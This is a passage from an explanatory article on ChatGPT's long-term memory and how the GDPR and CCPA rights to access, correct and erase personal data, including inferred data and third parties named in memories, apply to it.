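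The 18 people in China whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed protected themselves by sharing less and leaving out identifying details. This doesn't depend on the delete button, but it makes memory less useful. ChatGPT can't account for an allergy when recommending recipes, for example, if the user hasn't mentioned it.

### Rights of access and erasure

EU and California law gives people rights over remembered information regardless of which controls ChatGPT offers. The EU's GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A memory that a user is vegetarian fits this definition whether the user said so or ChatGPT inferred it from a year of recipes.

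Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and ask why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company expects to keep it. Article 16 lets them correct mistakes. Article 17 lets them have data erased in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. Exceptions include data the company needs for legal claims. The company normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

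The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents similar rights to see, correct and delete personal information. Businesses have 45 days to respond to a request and can extend that once by another 45. Inferences count as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or behavior. Since 2025, the law has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it.

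California's right to delete is narrower than its right to see, because it covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. Suppose ChatGPT inferred from several chats that a user was pregnant. She could demand to see that inference, but OpenAI might argue that it didn't collect the inference from her and so needn't delete it. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't depend on where the data came from.

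Users can request a copy of their data in ChatGPT's settings or through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, and OpenAI tells them to allow up to seven days. The copy may not include everything ChatGPT remembers. When Zaman and Hoque exported their data from two other chatbots, Gemini and Claude, they found no separate memory field. A user who wants everything could make a formal access request that names remembered information and inferences. If OpenAI then left out the memory state, its response would be hard to reconcile with Article 15 unless an exception applied.

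The audit doesn't show that OpenAI broke the deletion rules in the GDPR or the CCPA. The auditors used the buttons in the settings and waited two days, but the GDPR generally allows a month for a response and the CCPA allows 45 days. To test compliance, they would have to submit formal requests, wait for the deadline to pass and then question ChatGPT again.

Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which warns that correcting or erasing data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model trained on it. That problem doesn't affect memories stored as text, but it could affect any chats and memories that OpenAI has used for training.

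Jarin and colleagues say that applying deletion rights to generative AI remains a technical and regulatory challenge. They recommend that regulators apply existing GDPR and CCPA rights to long-term memory. Companies would have to disclose all information about a user that can influence later answers, and deleted information could no longer appear in an answer or affect one. Regulators would also encourage companies to make memory opt-in and to limit what it collects.

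Both laws already seem broad enough to cover memory, so the proposed standard for deletion is the more useful part. Outsiders could test whether an assistant meets it by asking the assistant questions, as the auditors did. They would still need a regulator with access to the company's systems to detect information that the assistant keeps but doesn't reveal.

Jarin and colleagues also mention DROP, California's online platform for requesting data deletion. It won't help users delete what ChatGPT remembers, because it sends requests to data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with.

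People who appear in someone else's memories have rights too. For example, a man whose former partner told ChatGPT about his drinking could ask OpenAI under the GDPR to give him a copy of that information or to erase it, but he would first have to suspect that it existed. OpenAI would then have to find him in another person's account, where he might appear only as "my ex", and decide how much it could tell him without revealing what she had said in private.
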